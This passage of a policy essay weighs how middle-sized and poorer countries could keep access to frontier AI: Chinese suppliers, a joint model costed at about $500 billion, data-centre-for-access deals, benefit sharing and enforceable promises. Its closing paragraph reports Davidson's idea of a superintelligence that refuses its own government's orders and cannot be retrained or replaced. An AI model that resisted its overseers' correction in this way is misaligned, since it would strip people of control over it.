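Open-weight models could also fall further behind closed ones. Their developers learn a lot from the best closed models' answers, and Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that this will become much harder if only the US government and a few companies can use those models. Meanwhile, American developers would use their best models to build the next ones. There is little evidence yet that the gap is widening rapidly, since Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose only slightly between late 2025 and early 2026. But some open-weight developers have begun to restrict their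 models. Tunguz, an investor, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released a small model freely in August but put its flagship behind a review aimed at very large hosting companies.

### China as a second supplier

Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI protects a country if one of them withdraws its service, but not if the US government restricts both. In June, OpenAI was also under pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

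A Chinese company could sell access to models running in China, so the buyer would not need its own chips. But China has far less compute than the United States, and would probably serve its own users first in a shortage. CSIS also warns of surveillance and of dependence on Chinese systems and workers. A tax office might accept those risks when translating leaflets, but probably not when handling tax returns.

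China may be more useful to such a country as a bargaining tool. In a plan for Forethought, Davidson argues that allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can press the United States for access only if they have a credible alternative. He thinks they should be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses them AI they need for their security. In the extreme case, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States.

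Davidson acknowledges that few politicians would consider this today. It would also be dangerous for countries that rely on American troops, and China might refuse them its best models later. The threat could still have some effect if American officials thought there was even a small chance that an ally would carry it out.

### A jointly built model

Several countries could instead build a frontier model together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years:

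| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three million advanced chips and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, many of them from American AI companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
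| Use of foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht says these are rough guesses. The total comes to $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which he considers the most likely first members. He told 80,000 Hours in June that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, so by his reckoning the price is now at least $600 billion.

The countries could afford it, but they would need American help. Nvidia would have to sell them the chips, and their engineers would work slowly without American coding agents. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for research on rival ones. To protect its chip supply, the group could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. But the United States could offer one member a better deal for leaving, or reduce its military help to Europe.

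Leicht and Davidson both advise against starting such a project now. Davidson thinks catching up would be too hard, so he would try to secure access to American models, with China as the alternative. Leicht also prefers access deals, but he thinks a country can be sure of having the best AI only if it owns a frontier model. He would support the project if the United States blocked access deals or stopped sending chips to allied data centres, and if governments were willing to pay. He doesn't expect that to happen, because few finance ministers would borrow so much for such an uncertain result.

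Both strategies therefore depend on the same Dutch, Korean and Japanese technology. A government that used it to protect a joint AI project would have less left to bargain with when seeking access to American models.

A cheaper project would aim to stay a few months behind the best models. Leicht considers this pointless as an answer to an American ban. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, followers will struggle to copy them and a second-best model won't be enough, and that without restrictions, countries would do better to import the best models.

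This is too pessimistic for uses where a lag matters little. A country that lost American models for a year would be very glad to have a slightly older one for its hospitals, though an existing open-weight model might meet that need. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The US think tank Brookings proposes that middle-sized countries concentrate on critical and regulated services, where security and control matter more than cost. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht also supports some domestic capability below the frontier, alongside imports from several suppliers.

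### Why the United States might keep selling

American AI companies have strong reasons to oppose bans, since foreign customers help pay the enormous cost of training. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the June order disproportionate.

The US government also wants the world to use American AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised allies "full-stack" export packages, which combine chips, models and other products. If the government often cut off foreign customers, more of them would buy from China. Several allies also supply chipmaking machines, memory or electricity that American AI companies need.

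These incentives did not prevent the June order. Leicht says the government acted out of concern about cybersecurity at home and barely considered the effect on allies. Officials who fear an attack within days may not think much about lost sales over the next ten years. But commercial and diplomatic pressure may help explain why the ban ended so quickly.

The incentives also weaken as AI gets cheaper. In the demand example, a monopolist that leaves the country loses 2,025 in profit, while the country loses 1,012.5. If several American suppliers sell at cost, they lose nothing by leaving, but the country loses 4,050 if it has no other model. Davidson argues that using more AI makes a country costlier to cut off. But it also makes the country more vulnerable, and if competition keeps prices low, the country itself may bear most of the extra cost.

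### Access in return for data centres

Leicht's main proposal is that countries offer American companies electricity and a place to build quickly. In return, the companies would promise to sell each host the same models they sell in the United States, at the same time. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI company would probably accept such a deal if a country could get a gigawatt running within one to two years.

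If the company broke its promise, the host could cut off electricity to a site that cost about $41 billion. If the US government ordered the company to break its promise, the company would have a strong reason to lobby for an exception. But it would have to obey the order in the meantime, so cutting off the power would punish the company for its government's decision.

Leicht said in June that he knew of no deal with such a guarantee. He prefers contracts with companies because the US government tends to bring other disputes into its technology deals. In December 2025, it brought food safety standards into talks over a technology agreement with Britain.

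A commercial guarantee would not cover a model like Mythos, which few American firms can use either. A country that wanted access would have to agree on security standards with the United States. Its banks and power companies might have to improve their defences and cut ties with Chinese suppliers before they could use the model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle-sized countries should compete in putting imported AI to good use, but also says they need lasting guarantees of access.

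### Sharing the benefits of AI

Most poor countries can't offer a gigawatt of electricity within two years. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines how richer countries and AI companies could still help them benefit from AI, by sharing inputs for making it such as computing power and data, giving them access to finished models, or handing over part of the profits. Malawi, for example, might get computing time for its universities, a free medical model for its clinics, or cash for its government.

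Each option has drawbacks. The computing time is of little use without trained researchers, and the clinics depend on whoever runs the medical model. Cash is the most flexible option but gives Malawi no say over AI. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing could spread dangerous abilities, and that donors could pressure poor countries by threatening to stop sharing. Sharing may also be unnecessary where companies would have sold AI cheaply anyway.

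*Sharing the AI Windfall* looks at what the United States could ask for in return. An ally might get closely monitored access to a private model if it agreed to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Taiwan might get more military protection in exchange for a secure supply of chips. A rival might get AI for defending its computer networks if it gave up some of its most dangerous research.

The essay distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. A payment or a medical AI model improves people's lives without much changing the balance of power between countries, whereas a vote on how the most powerful AI is used, or unrestricted use of it, does change that balance. China would probably demand a share of power before it stopped building advanced AI, because stopping would mean giving up its main protection against American dominance.

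### Why a promise might not hold

A government can promise access today and withdraw it later. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests treaties, inspections, and valuable assets that a government would lose if it broke its promise. Countries could also start with small steps that either side could reverse.

These methods work only while the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. Suppose an ally's supplies are worth 5% of the leader's output, and the leader would gain 2% by keeping its best AI to itself. It would then keep its promise. But if its economy grew tenfold and the value of the supplies stayed the same, they would be worth only 0.5% of its output, and it would break the promise if doing so still gained it 2%. The promise would last longer if the supplies became more valuable as AI spread, as copper or chipmaking machines might.

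A country can reduce this risk by asking for things that the leader can't easily take back. A model running on the country's own computers is harder to cut off than access over the internet, though it will become outdated. The leader is also less likely to let its best model run there, because it could not stop the country from misusing or copying it.

Davidson discusses a much more extreme guarantee, under which allies could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access after building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He would expect this only once governments fully understood what such AI could do. Even then, the United States would be unlikely to give allies that power, and an ally that used it would destroy the machines it wanted access to.

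Davidson also suggests building superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States attack or dominate other countries. A similar design could guarantee other countries equal access to the best AI. But the guarantee would fail if American officials could retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one. To make the guarantee permanent, the United States would have to hand some of its political and military power to AI for good, which he accepts Americans might consider insane.
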